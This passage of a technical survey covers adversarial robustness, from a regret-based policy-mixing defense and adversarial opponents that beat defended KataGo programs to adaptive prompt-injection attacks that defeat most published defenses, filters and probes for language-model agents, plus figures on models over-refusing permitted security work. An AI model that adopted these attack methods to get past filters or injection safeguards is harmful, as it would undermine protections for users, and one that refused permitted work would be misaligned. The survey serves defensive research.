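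Training adds one policy at a time. Each step searches for a new policy and an attacker that together maximize the new policy's lead over the best existing policy under that attacker. The attacker is therefore chosen to expose a gap in the collection, not to cause the most damage. Most experiments used five policies.

After deployment, the agent picks a policy at random for each episode, observes the total reward, and gives more weight to policies that have done well. If $w_i(\pi)$ is the probability of choosing policy $\pi$ in episode $i$, $R_i$ is that episode's reward and $\beta$ is a learning rate, the new probabilities are

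$$w_{t+1}(\pi)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{i=1}^{t}\hat R_i(\pi)\Big)$$

where $\hat R_i(\pi)$ is $R_i/w_i(\pi)$ if the agent used $\pi$ in episode $i$ and zero otherwise. Dividing by the probability makes up for the fact that the agent tries some policies less often than others.

A standard theorem limits the regret, which is how much less the agent earns than it would have earned by always using the best policy in its collection. With $N$ policies, $T$ episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the expected regret per episode is at most

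$$2H\sqrt{\frac{N\log N}{T}}$$

This bound holds even if the attacker changes strategy every episode. For five policies and 800 episodes, it is about 20% of the highest possible return, and reducing it to 2% would take 80,000 episodes. In the experiments, the agent learned much faster than the bound guarantees, finding its best policy within 800 episodes against attackers that did not change strategy.

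The theorem compares the agent only with the policies in its own collection. Liu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can efficiently guarantee low regret against the best of all possible policies, even if the attacker has only one possible false reading in each state. Their proof uses states that look interchangeable to the agent but have very different rewards and dynamics, so it may not apply to robots under small perturbations. They also describe a problem with two states and two actions in which a nearly optimal collection needs at least $2^H$ policies.

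The table compares PROTECTED with WocaR-PPO. Each entry gives the nominal return, then the lowest return under random noise, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Task | WocaR-PPO | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 → 2,390 | 3,652 → 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 → 2,722 | 6,319 → 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 → 4,269 | 7,095 → 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 → 3,164 | 5,769 → 4,312 |

PROTECTED's attacked return was clearly higher on Walker2d and Ant. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, its lead was under 150 points, much less than the variation between episodes. Part of the gain on Walker2d probably comes from better walking, since PROTECTED's nominal return there was 52% higher than WocaR-PPO's. PROTECTED took about twice as long to train as earlier defenses.

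These tests vary the attack method but not the kind of perturbation, because all four attacks falsify observations within the same budget. In principle, the agent could adapt to altered physics in the same way, since it chooses a policy using only its total reward. That would work only if one of its policies happened to suit the new conditions.

PROTECTED also assumes that the attacker can't falsify the rewards and that the agent can tolerate many poor episodes while it learns. Its strongest test attack was designed for an adaptive agent, but the attacker commits to one strategy and the agent then finds its best response. In other tests on Ant, Liu and colleagues switched PA-AD on and off, periodically or at random, and PROTECTED earned more on average than the fixed agents. They did not test an attacker that adapts its attack to the policy the agent currently favors.

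## Defended Go programs against newly trained opponents

An agent that fails under attack may not have learned its task well enough. That explanation can be tested on Go programs, because they play better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent plays badly. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, a team member who was a novice at Go beat it convincingly.

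*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defenses. The defended programs rarely or never lost to the original attacker, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

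The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save. An amateur would avoid the loss by first capturing the small group inside the ring, which is easy because that group has few liberties. In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggests that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for branching groups but fails when the stones form a loop.

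KataGo chooses moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. The number of visits, or passes through the search tree, measures how much it searches before each move. At an estimated 64 visits, KataGo's December 2023 network is already stronger than any human on record. The original attacker won 97% of its games against an earlier network at 4,096 visits, and it still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million.

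Wang and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of KataGo, just as a learned adversary trains against a fixed robot policy. The attacker had no access to the weights or gradients of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position and did so in its own search to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against a copy with very little search and moved to stronger ones as the attacker's win rate rose.

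### A threat model without an epsilon

KataGo always sees the true board, so none of the attack budgets for false observations applies here. The attacker makes only legal moves under the usual rules and controls only which positions arise. KataGo learned mostly from games against itself, in which such rings were rare, so its network can be accurate on average but badly wrong about them.

The worst case still has a clear definition. Let $W(\pi,\sigma)$ be the share of games that program $\pi$ wins against opponent $\sigma$ when they alternate colors. Perfect play guarantees at least half, and a program's exploitability is how far it can fall short of that:

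$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\tfrac{1}{2}-\min_{\sigma}W(\pi,\sigma)$$

An attacker that wins 91% of its games proves an exploitability of at least 0.41. A weaker attacker proves less.

Tseng and colleagues set no budget for the attacker and ask how much computing it takes to train one that wins a given share of games while using no more computing per move than the program. The computing used to train any successful attacker is an upper limit on that amount. For winning half the games, the computing used to train the program itself is always an upper limit, because an equally strong copy would win half.

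They also ask whether a person of ordinary skill could take over from the program at some point and turn a loss into a win. All the defended programs fail this test, because amateurs can answer all the attacks correctly almost every time.

### Three defenses and their attackers

The table lists the main results. Compute is the total used to train the attacker, as a percentage of the total used to train the defended program. It includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker that the new one started from. All attackers used 600 visits per move.

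| Program | Attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, June 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Known positions, May 2023 | Retrained original | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
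| Known positions, May 2024 | Large-ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Large-ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from round nine | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from round nine | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Original | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Transformer | Retrained original | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

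### Training on positions from the known attack

In December 2022, Wu added the simplest defense to KataGo's official training by starting some practice games from positions with a ring. These made up 0.08% of practice games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program stopped losing to the original attacker.

The defended KataGo remained vulnerable to variations of the attack. One new attacker learned to build nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, possibly because the training had left fewer shapes that worked. Another exploited a different weakness by setting up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones, apparently to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the recapture, and one of the attacker's otherwise doomed groups then survived. This "gift" attack lost most of its effect when KataGo searched much beyond 1,024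 visits.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to the program's training. By May, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older attacker against the May version. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. The retraining took 293 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), or 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the program.

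A person can carry out this attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the large-ring games and beat the December 2023 program at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, without computer help during the game. He needed more than 20 attempts to win by imitating the narrower ring attack, even at only 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

For their second defense, Tseng and colleagues started with the undefended 2022 program and the original attacker. In each round, they trained the program against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the updated program. RARL and ATLA alternate training in the same way for robots. The program played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill.

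Each version quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also beat the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. But the attacker from the ninth round, which the final program never trained against, beat the final program in 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

All nine attackers built rings and differed mainly in the ring's size, its position and the shape of the group inside it. A person who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all, but the program had to learn each variation separately. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language summary of the work, Wu explains that ring fights, like ordinary fights between large groups, can take an enormous number of forms, and that the network seems to carry over too little of what it learns from one kind of fight to the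 other.

Whether attack or defense takes less compute depends on which training is counted. The final attacker used 26% as much compute in total as the Go program, but 77% of the program's compute went to ordinary training before the first round. Within the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenses took 282, so finding each new attack took about 18 times as much compute as learning to resist it. The defender in this experiment had to do both, because it needed an attack to train against.

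An outsider would not have the attackers from the earlier rounds. To imitate this, Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers against the final program, one starting from an early version of the original attacker and the other from the finished version. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The defense seems to give some protection against outsiders when the program searches more deeply. The amount of protection is uncertain because the original attacker also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

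### A different network architecture

Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighboring points. Wu had suggested that this local processing might explain the network's trouble with large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play. After 563 GPU-days of training, it played at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits. With more search, it won two of three games against professionals.

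The original attacker, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. That further training took 409 GPU-days, somewhat less than training the transformer took. In total, though, the attacker used almost five times as much compute as the transformer, so the result is weak evidence that such a program can be attacked with little compute.

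The transformer experiment is better evidence about the cause of the weakness. The new attacker beat both the transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison, and the transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where it had less distance to cover. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how to handle a ring. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

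### The cost in ordinary playing strength

The repeated rounds have the clearest measured cost. At 4,096 visits, the final program had an estimated Elo rating of 5,017, which is 107 points below the undefended program. On the Elo scale, a difference of $d$ points corresponds to an expected score for the stronger player of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

or 65% for 107 points. In direct games, the undefended program won 66%. The defended one still far outplays people, since the highest human rating on record was 3,877 at the time.

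Some of this loss may not come from the defense. To simplify the additional training, Tseng and colleagues used only one set of Go rules and switched off several of KataGo's usual training techniques. They did not train a comparison program under the same conditions without games against an attacker. Preliminary tests still point to a tradeoff. When ordinary games supplied 80% or less of the training data, playing strength often dropped sharply, and when they supplied 95% or more, the program learned to resist the attack more slowly.

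For training on known positions, nobody separated any loss in playing strength caused by the defense from the gains of continued training. The May 2024 program was slightly stronger than the December 2023 one, with estimated ratings of 3,967 and 3,951 at 64 visits, so any loss was smaller than those gains. The transformer was weaker than convolutional networks that used the same computing per move, and it learned more slowly, but these drawbacks came from its architecture rather than from any robust training.

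### What carries over from Go

In Go, as in the robot experiments, a program's success against an attack it had trained on was a poor predictor of its success against a new one. Failed attacks could also make a program look more robust than it was. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the programs they had trained against, but the ninth-round attacker beat all of those programs, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier attackers had probably stopped improving too soon.

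The transformer and the comparison network became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they got better at Go during training. This makes it unlikely that robot agents fail under attack only because they are mediocre at their tasks, although it doesn't show that better robots would be equally vulnerable.

Skill and robustness do not fundamentally conflict in Go because it is a two-player zero-sum game in which both players see the whole board. A perfect player gets at least the theoretical result against every opponent, so the same strategy is best against ordinary players and attackers, and any loss of strength comes from imperfect training. Robots lack this guarantee because preparing for false sensor readings can require a different policy.

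More search can also make a Go program harder to beat, because the game's exact rules let it test moves before playing them. Raising the May 2024 program's search from 4,096 to 65,536 visits lowered the attacker's win rate from 75% to 56%. A policy that reacts directly to sensor readings can't search ahead like this unless it has a good model of its surroundings.

Tseng and colleagues propose training against a wider range of attackers, or using game-theoretic methods that keep a growing collection of strategies, as GRAD does for robots. They also suggest a defense that updates the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. They tested none of these on Go.

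### KataGo since 2024

The latest network in the experiments is from May 2024. KataGo released a larger design that month, but testing it would have required changes to the attack software. KataGo's training log lists a still larger network in April 2026. KataGo released transformer networks that summer, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei says in *Transformers are here* that they misread complicated fights less often. Neither source reports a test against ring attacks.

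The new architecture alone is unlikely to remove the vulnerability, given how the 2024 transformer performed. Other researchers tested a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers on a set of ring positions that same year. Tseng and colleagues report that it was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, also beat KataGo with ordinary play, winning their match two games to one, as Kang reported in *Shin Jin-seo Comes Back to Beat KataGo* (2026). Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the *Yangcheng Evening News* report *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats KataGo* (2026). Shin won the second game by protecting the lead from his handicap rather than by building a ring.

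In an August livestream, former world champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotic, seemingly foolish moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (Phoenix, *Go Champion Ke Jie Shares a Sure Way to Beat AI*, 2026). Phoenix's coverage doesn't include a KataGo version or a win rate, so it is unclear how often the 2026 networks would lose to such play or to a newly trained attacker.

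## Language-model and robot agents trained against attacks

The attackers in earlier experiments changed observations, actions or forces, or chose moves in a game. An agent built on a large language model reads text and uses tools, such as an email account or a web browser, to do tasks for a user. An attacker can write instructions into a web page or calendar entry that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer forbids.

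Some robots now run on similar models, which take in camera images and written instructions. Attackers can add bounded noise to those images, as they did to Atari screens.

### Attacks without an epsilon

Prompt injection falsifies observations, as in an SA-MDP, but only some of them, since the attacker can alter what a tool returns but usually not the user's request. No $\ell_\infty$ ball limits the change, and the size of a change is a poor measure of its harm, because one added word can reverse the meaning of a sentence while a whole added paragraph may do nothing. The attacker is limited by where the text can appear, how many attempts are possible and how much of the agent's behavior is visible. The Go attackers worked under similar conditions, since they could make any legal move.

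The attacker also has a goal of its own, whereas SA-RL's attacker gains only when the agent does worse. Someone who wants a copy of a user's emails may not care whether the agent finishes the user's task. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which tested seven commercial models, reports that attacks trained by reinforcement learning can succeed while the agent completes as many user tasks as it does without an attack.

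### Counting completed tasks

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or team chat, and the attacker's text appears where outside text normally would, such as in the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that program code checks the final state of the simulation, for example whether an email was sent, so no language model has to judge the result.

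An agent's utility is the share of user tasks it completes without an attack, and its utility under attack is the share it completes when attacked. These correspond to nominal and attacked return. Because the attacker has a separate goal, testers also need to measure the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

Let $U$ be the utility under attack and $A$ the attack success rate. The share $S$ of runs in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack fails then satisfies

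$$\max(0,\,U-A)\ \le\ S\ \le\ \min(U,\,1-A)$$

If the agent completes 70% of user tasks under attack and the attacker succeeds in 40% of runs, $S$ may be anywhere from 30% to 60%. An agent can therefore have high utility under attack and still cause serious harm, a combination that has no counterpart in the robot experiments.

### Twelve defenses, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero in their original tests, which used either a fixed list of known attacks or a generic search with little computing power.

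The adaptive attacks all work by repeatedly proposing texts, measuring how close each came to succeeding, and revising the best attempts. One version uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the attacks. Another uses a language model to revise earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues also used a gradient attack on one defense and held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They chose the attack they expected to work best against each defense, and checked the successes by hand because automated scorers can be fooled too.

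The defenses fall into four families:

- Prompting defenses add instructions. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds a protective prompt found by optimization.
- Trained defenses, which are Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters, which are Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor, use a separate model to flag suspicious text.
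- Hidden checks rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel tests whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret key. MELON runs the agent again with a different request and looks for tool calls that occur both times.

In jailbreak tests, the adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. They also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Data Sentinel. The next table covers the defenses that Nasr and colleagues combined with two commercial models on AgentDojo. "Fixed" is the success rate of the benchmark's standard attack text, and "adaptive" is the success rate of the search attack.

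| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility | Fixed | Adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, utility | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 75% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 42% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 54% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 77% | 0% | 75% |
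| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 61% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 66% | 0% | 71% |

A model that resists the fixed attack can still be vulnerable to the search. Undefended GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts, since the fixed attack is a single text and the search could try up to 800. But against undefended Gemini, the median successful search needed only 13 queries.

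On Gemini, only PIGuard lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks by more than 11 points. This fits Nasr and colleagues' claim that the prompting defenses add no robustness beyond the undefended model. The claim doesn't fit GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios per test, that 28-point drop is nearly four times its standard error. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time, but the search ran only once per scenario.

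On 29 scenarios that both the human contestants and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best contestant who tried all 29 reached 75%. The comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people could work on each scenario and the search had one run. Still, testing with the search underestimated what an attacker could do, as testing with PA-AD alone did for some robots.

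### Training on known attacks

MetaSecAlign most closely resembles the attack-driven defenses for robots. It is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to ignore prompt injections written from templates.

| Model | Utility | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The training made attacks slower to find but hardly less successful. Practice on ring positions likewise failed to protect KataGo from new attackers. Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers, where training on precomputed attacks also failed. Training helped image classifiers only when the developer kept searching for new attacks throughout, and only against the kind of attack used in training. Few of the twelve defenses did anything similar. One that did, Data Sentinel, trained its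 detector against an adapting opponent, but the new attacks still got past it.

Nominal return rose with MetaSecAlign, which completed 71 of the 97 user tasks (73%), compared with 55 for Llama. The fine-tuning may have improved the model's tool use for reasons unrelated to attacks, so the gain is weak evidence about whether robustness itself helps.

### What filters and fixed plans cost

The filters Protect AI and PIGuard each cut Gemini's completed tasks from 72 of 97 to 38 because they flagged harmless text. MELON and Model Armor each reduced the number by about 15. PromptGuard barely reduced it but gave almost no protection. A less sensitive filter would let the agent finish more tasks, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still provide its modest protection if it were made less sensitive.

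Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL and IPIGuard, in which the agent plans its tool calls before it reads any outside text. An injected instruction can't add a step to a finished plan, so the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. This guarantee resembles a certified bound, and also the robustness of an agent that ignores its observations. It holds because the text can't influence which tools the agent uses, so the agent also can't handle a task like "do what the email asks". Nasr and colleagues note that these defenses noticeably reduce utility. The guarantee covers only the plan, so an attacker might still corrupt the facts that the agent copies into a planned message.

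### Several attempts at one agent

Some researchers now train a new attacker for each defended model, as SA-RL does for robots. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one attacker against the undefended model and one against each of two defended versions. It treats a test on the attacker's training examples as the harder one for the defense.

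Commercial developers publish results for finished models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes a benchmark, built with the security firm Gray Swan, of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that people wrote in a contest and that worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Among other developers' models, the rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best of them, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks are fixed, so this test is closer to the "fixed" columns above than to the "adaptive" ones.

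A success rate per attempt can make an agent look safer than it is. If scenario $i$ falls to a single attempt with probability $p_i$, and attempts are independent, then the average chance of success within $k$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]\ \le\ 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The two sides are equal when all scenarios are equally vulnerable. The next table compares that case with reported results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from another Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

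| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Expected if equally vulnerable | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, contest attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, contest attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.0% | 200 | about 100% | 58% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |

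The measured rates are all lower than they would be if every scenario were equally vulnerable, so the weaknesses are concentrated in some scenarios. On coding tasks, about 45 of 8,000 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but they broke 13 of 40 scenarios. The number of broken scenarios matters more to an attacker who can retry. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practice on the exact target and risk discovery if they try too often. But a single text on a public page can reach many agents.

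The coding attacks came from Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, and Anthropic then tested the new models with the resulting attacks. Andam and colleagues found that attacker settings tuned against one robot defense were usually not the strongest against another, so an attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might do better. If the earlier models included Opus 4.8, that would also explain part of its poor score. In a test where the agent operates a graphical interface, Shade trained directly on the test cases, and all its successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one of 14 scenarios.

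Opus 5's results are a large improvement whatever the exact numbers, but they don't show how much of it came from training against attacks, because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Safeguards around the model

Developers also add filters outside the model. Anthropic runs "probes" that inspect each tool result before the agent acts on it. On the coding test, the probes lowered the number of broken scenarios for Opus 5 from 13 to 4 out of 40. For Mythos 5, the number rose from 8 to 11, but this is more likely due to chance than to harm from the probes, since counts out of 40 are noisy.

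Browser tests of older models produced similar results. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and measured the share of attacks that worked.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The new safeguards reduced the rate far more than the choice of model did. How well they would withstand stronger attacks depends on whether the attacker can learn from them. Nasr and colleagues fed each filter's verdict and confidence score back to their attacker and got past every filter they tested, even when several were combined. A real attacker may not see those scores.

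The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no browser attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible ones, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The article also cites OpenAI's statement that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic reported how attack success rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later added results for GPT-5.6, which resisted attacks typed into the chat better than attacks that arrived through tools.

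### Excess refusals

A model trained to resist attacks may also refuse legitimate work. Anthropic tested this with 61 permitted but sensitive security requests, such as scanning a network, and ran each one ten times. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both completed 99.82%, although Opus 5 resisted injection far better. Sonnet 5, which did slightly better than Opus 5 on the coding attacks, completed only 91.55%. Anthropic acknowledged in the model's June 2026 card that it refused too often on such tests compared with Sonnet 4.6.

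The size of that loss depends on the test. Anthropic updated the evaluation and reported in September 2026 that Sonnet 5 completed 96.9% and Opus 5 99.7%, narrowing the gap from eight points to about three. The newer Mythos 5.1 completed 98.4%. In the same month, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones.

These requests all come from the user, so they don't measure how much usefulness an agent loses by resisting injection. A direct test would put harmless instructions in a document, such as a checklist the user wants the agent to follow, and count how often the agent wrongly ignores them. To measure the loss caused by robust training, a developer would also have to train the same model with and without it.

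The September card's scores are even harder to compare because its injection tests include a fallback that Anthropic's products use, in which a classifier can pass a request from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. The scores therefore measure the two models and the classifier together. A fallback may also lower the quality of the work, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

### Robots that follow written instructions

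A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot movements. Most tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and measure the share of tasks completed.

Models that score highly on LIBERO can still be very fragile. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors, including the camera angle, the lighting and the arm's starting position, and moderate changes reduced success from 95% to below 30%. Changes to the instruction had little effect, but further tests showed that models tended to ignore the instruction completely. The highway agent that scored 1.000 under every attack may likewise have seemed robust because it ignored its input. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) calls this kind of result "illusory robustness" and attributes it to overfitting. When it moved the objects in one set of tasks,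 the models OpenVLA and π0 completed none of the tasks, and π0.5 completed 38%.

*RoboSeed* (2026) reports a smaller drop for a newer model, ABot-M0, which completed 96.75% of the standard tasks and 80.03% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without extra training on those variants. The 80.03% averages over easy and hard changes, so it isn't comparable with the 30% from 2025, which covers only the most harmful changes.

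*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) varies the strength of each change. The table shows some of the success rates for GR00T N1.7.

| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the gripper's reported position | 59.5% | 33.5% | 16.5% |
| Noise in the joint readings | 66.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| Moved camera | 63.0% | 46.0% | 29.0% |
| Blur | 67.0% | 64.0% | 47.0% |
| Brightness | 62.0% | 66.5% | 61.0% |
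| Typing errors in the instruction | 61.0% | 56.0% | 42.5% |
| Reworded instruction | 61.5% | 62.0% | 61.0% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 72.0% | 78.5% | 81.5% |

Resistance to one kind of sensor noise again did not carry over to another. Errors in the joint readings barely affected the model, possibly because it makes little use of those readings, but it failed when the gripper's position was wrong. The rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 runs each and a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the small ups and downs for brightness can't be distinguished from chance.

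Random changes like these aren't designed to find the worst case. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) attacked a fine-tuned OpenVLA model through images and text and found it seriously vulnerable to every kind of attack tested. The paper's comparison attack for images pushes the robot's movements away from normal, as MAD does, so it may also be a weak test. The main measure, the failure rate under attack, includes tasks the robot would have failed anyway.

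### Robust fine-tuning

*RobustVLA* (2025) fine-tunes π0 and OpenVLA with the same kind of bounded noise as the Atari experiments. The image noise is 8/255, eight times the usual Atari budget, and the action noise is 0.03. The method weights robustness to changed inputs and to changed actions separately, which makes it similar to the regularization-based defenses. The paper tests 17 disturbances. The compared models completed between 64% and 94% of tasks with rotated images, but only between 21% and 45% with a constant error in the robot's actions.

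*RobustVLA* (2025), a separate paper with the same name, applies reinforcement learning to a model that can already do the tasks and tests it with noise in observations and actions. This setup most closely matches the robust training of simulated walkers, but the network is far larger.

Fine-tuning for one disturbance can remove an ability that a task needs. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes how making a vision-language-action (VLA) model robust to lighting can leave it unable to distinguish colors. Such a robot might succeed when there is one cup on the table but fail when it has to pick the red cup from several. Smoothing a gridworld policy can also remove an ability that the task needs.

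### Which findings hold at scale

Defenses for large agents can also look strong against fixed attacks and fail against adaptive ones, and they often fail more completely. SA-PPO and ATLA still beat undefended agents under PA-AD, whereas on Gemini most of the retested defenses ended within 11 points of no defense. The loss in nominal return also varies widely, as it did for robots. Some prompting defenses cause no loss, while some filters reduce the number of tasks the agent completes by almost half.

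The theory applies to language-model agents only by analogy. An injected command normally doesn't change what the user wants, so a perfect agent could ignore it without performing any worse, much like the optimal policy in Li and colleagues' 2024 theorem. But the theorem doesn't cover false facts that an attacker plants, such as a wrong meeting time, which the agent may have no way to detect. The total-variation bound and the smoothing certificates don't help either, since they need a limit on how far a text can change the agent's behavior or on how much an attacker can change the text.

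Image noise in robot attacks can be held to a fixed budget, as in the earlier experiments, so researchers could repeat those experiments almost exactly. None of these VLA evaluations reports testing the fine-tuned policy against an attacker trained over whole episodes, as in SA-RL or PA-AD. No developer's card reports an experiment like Tseng and colleagues' work on Go, which ran many rounds of attack and defense and compared the compute required.
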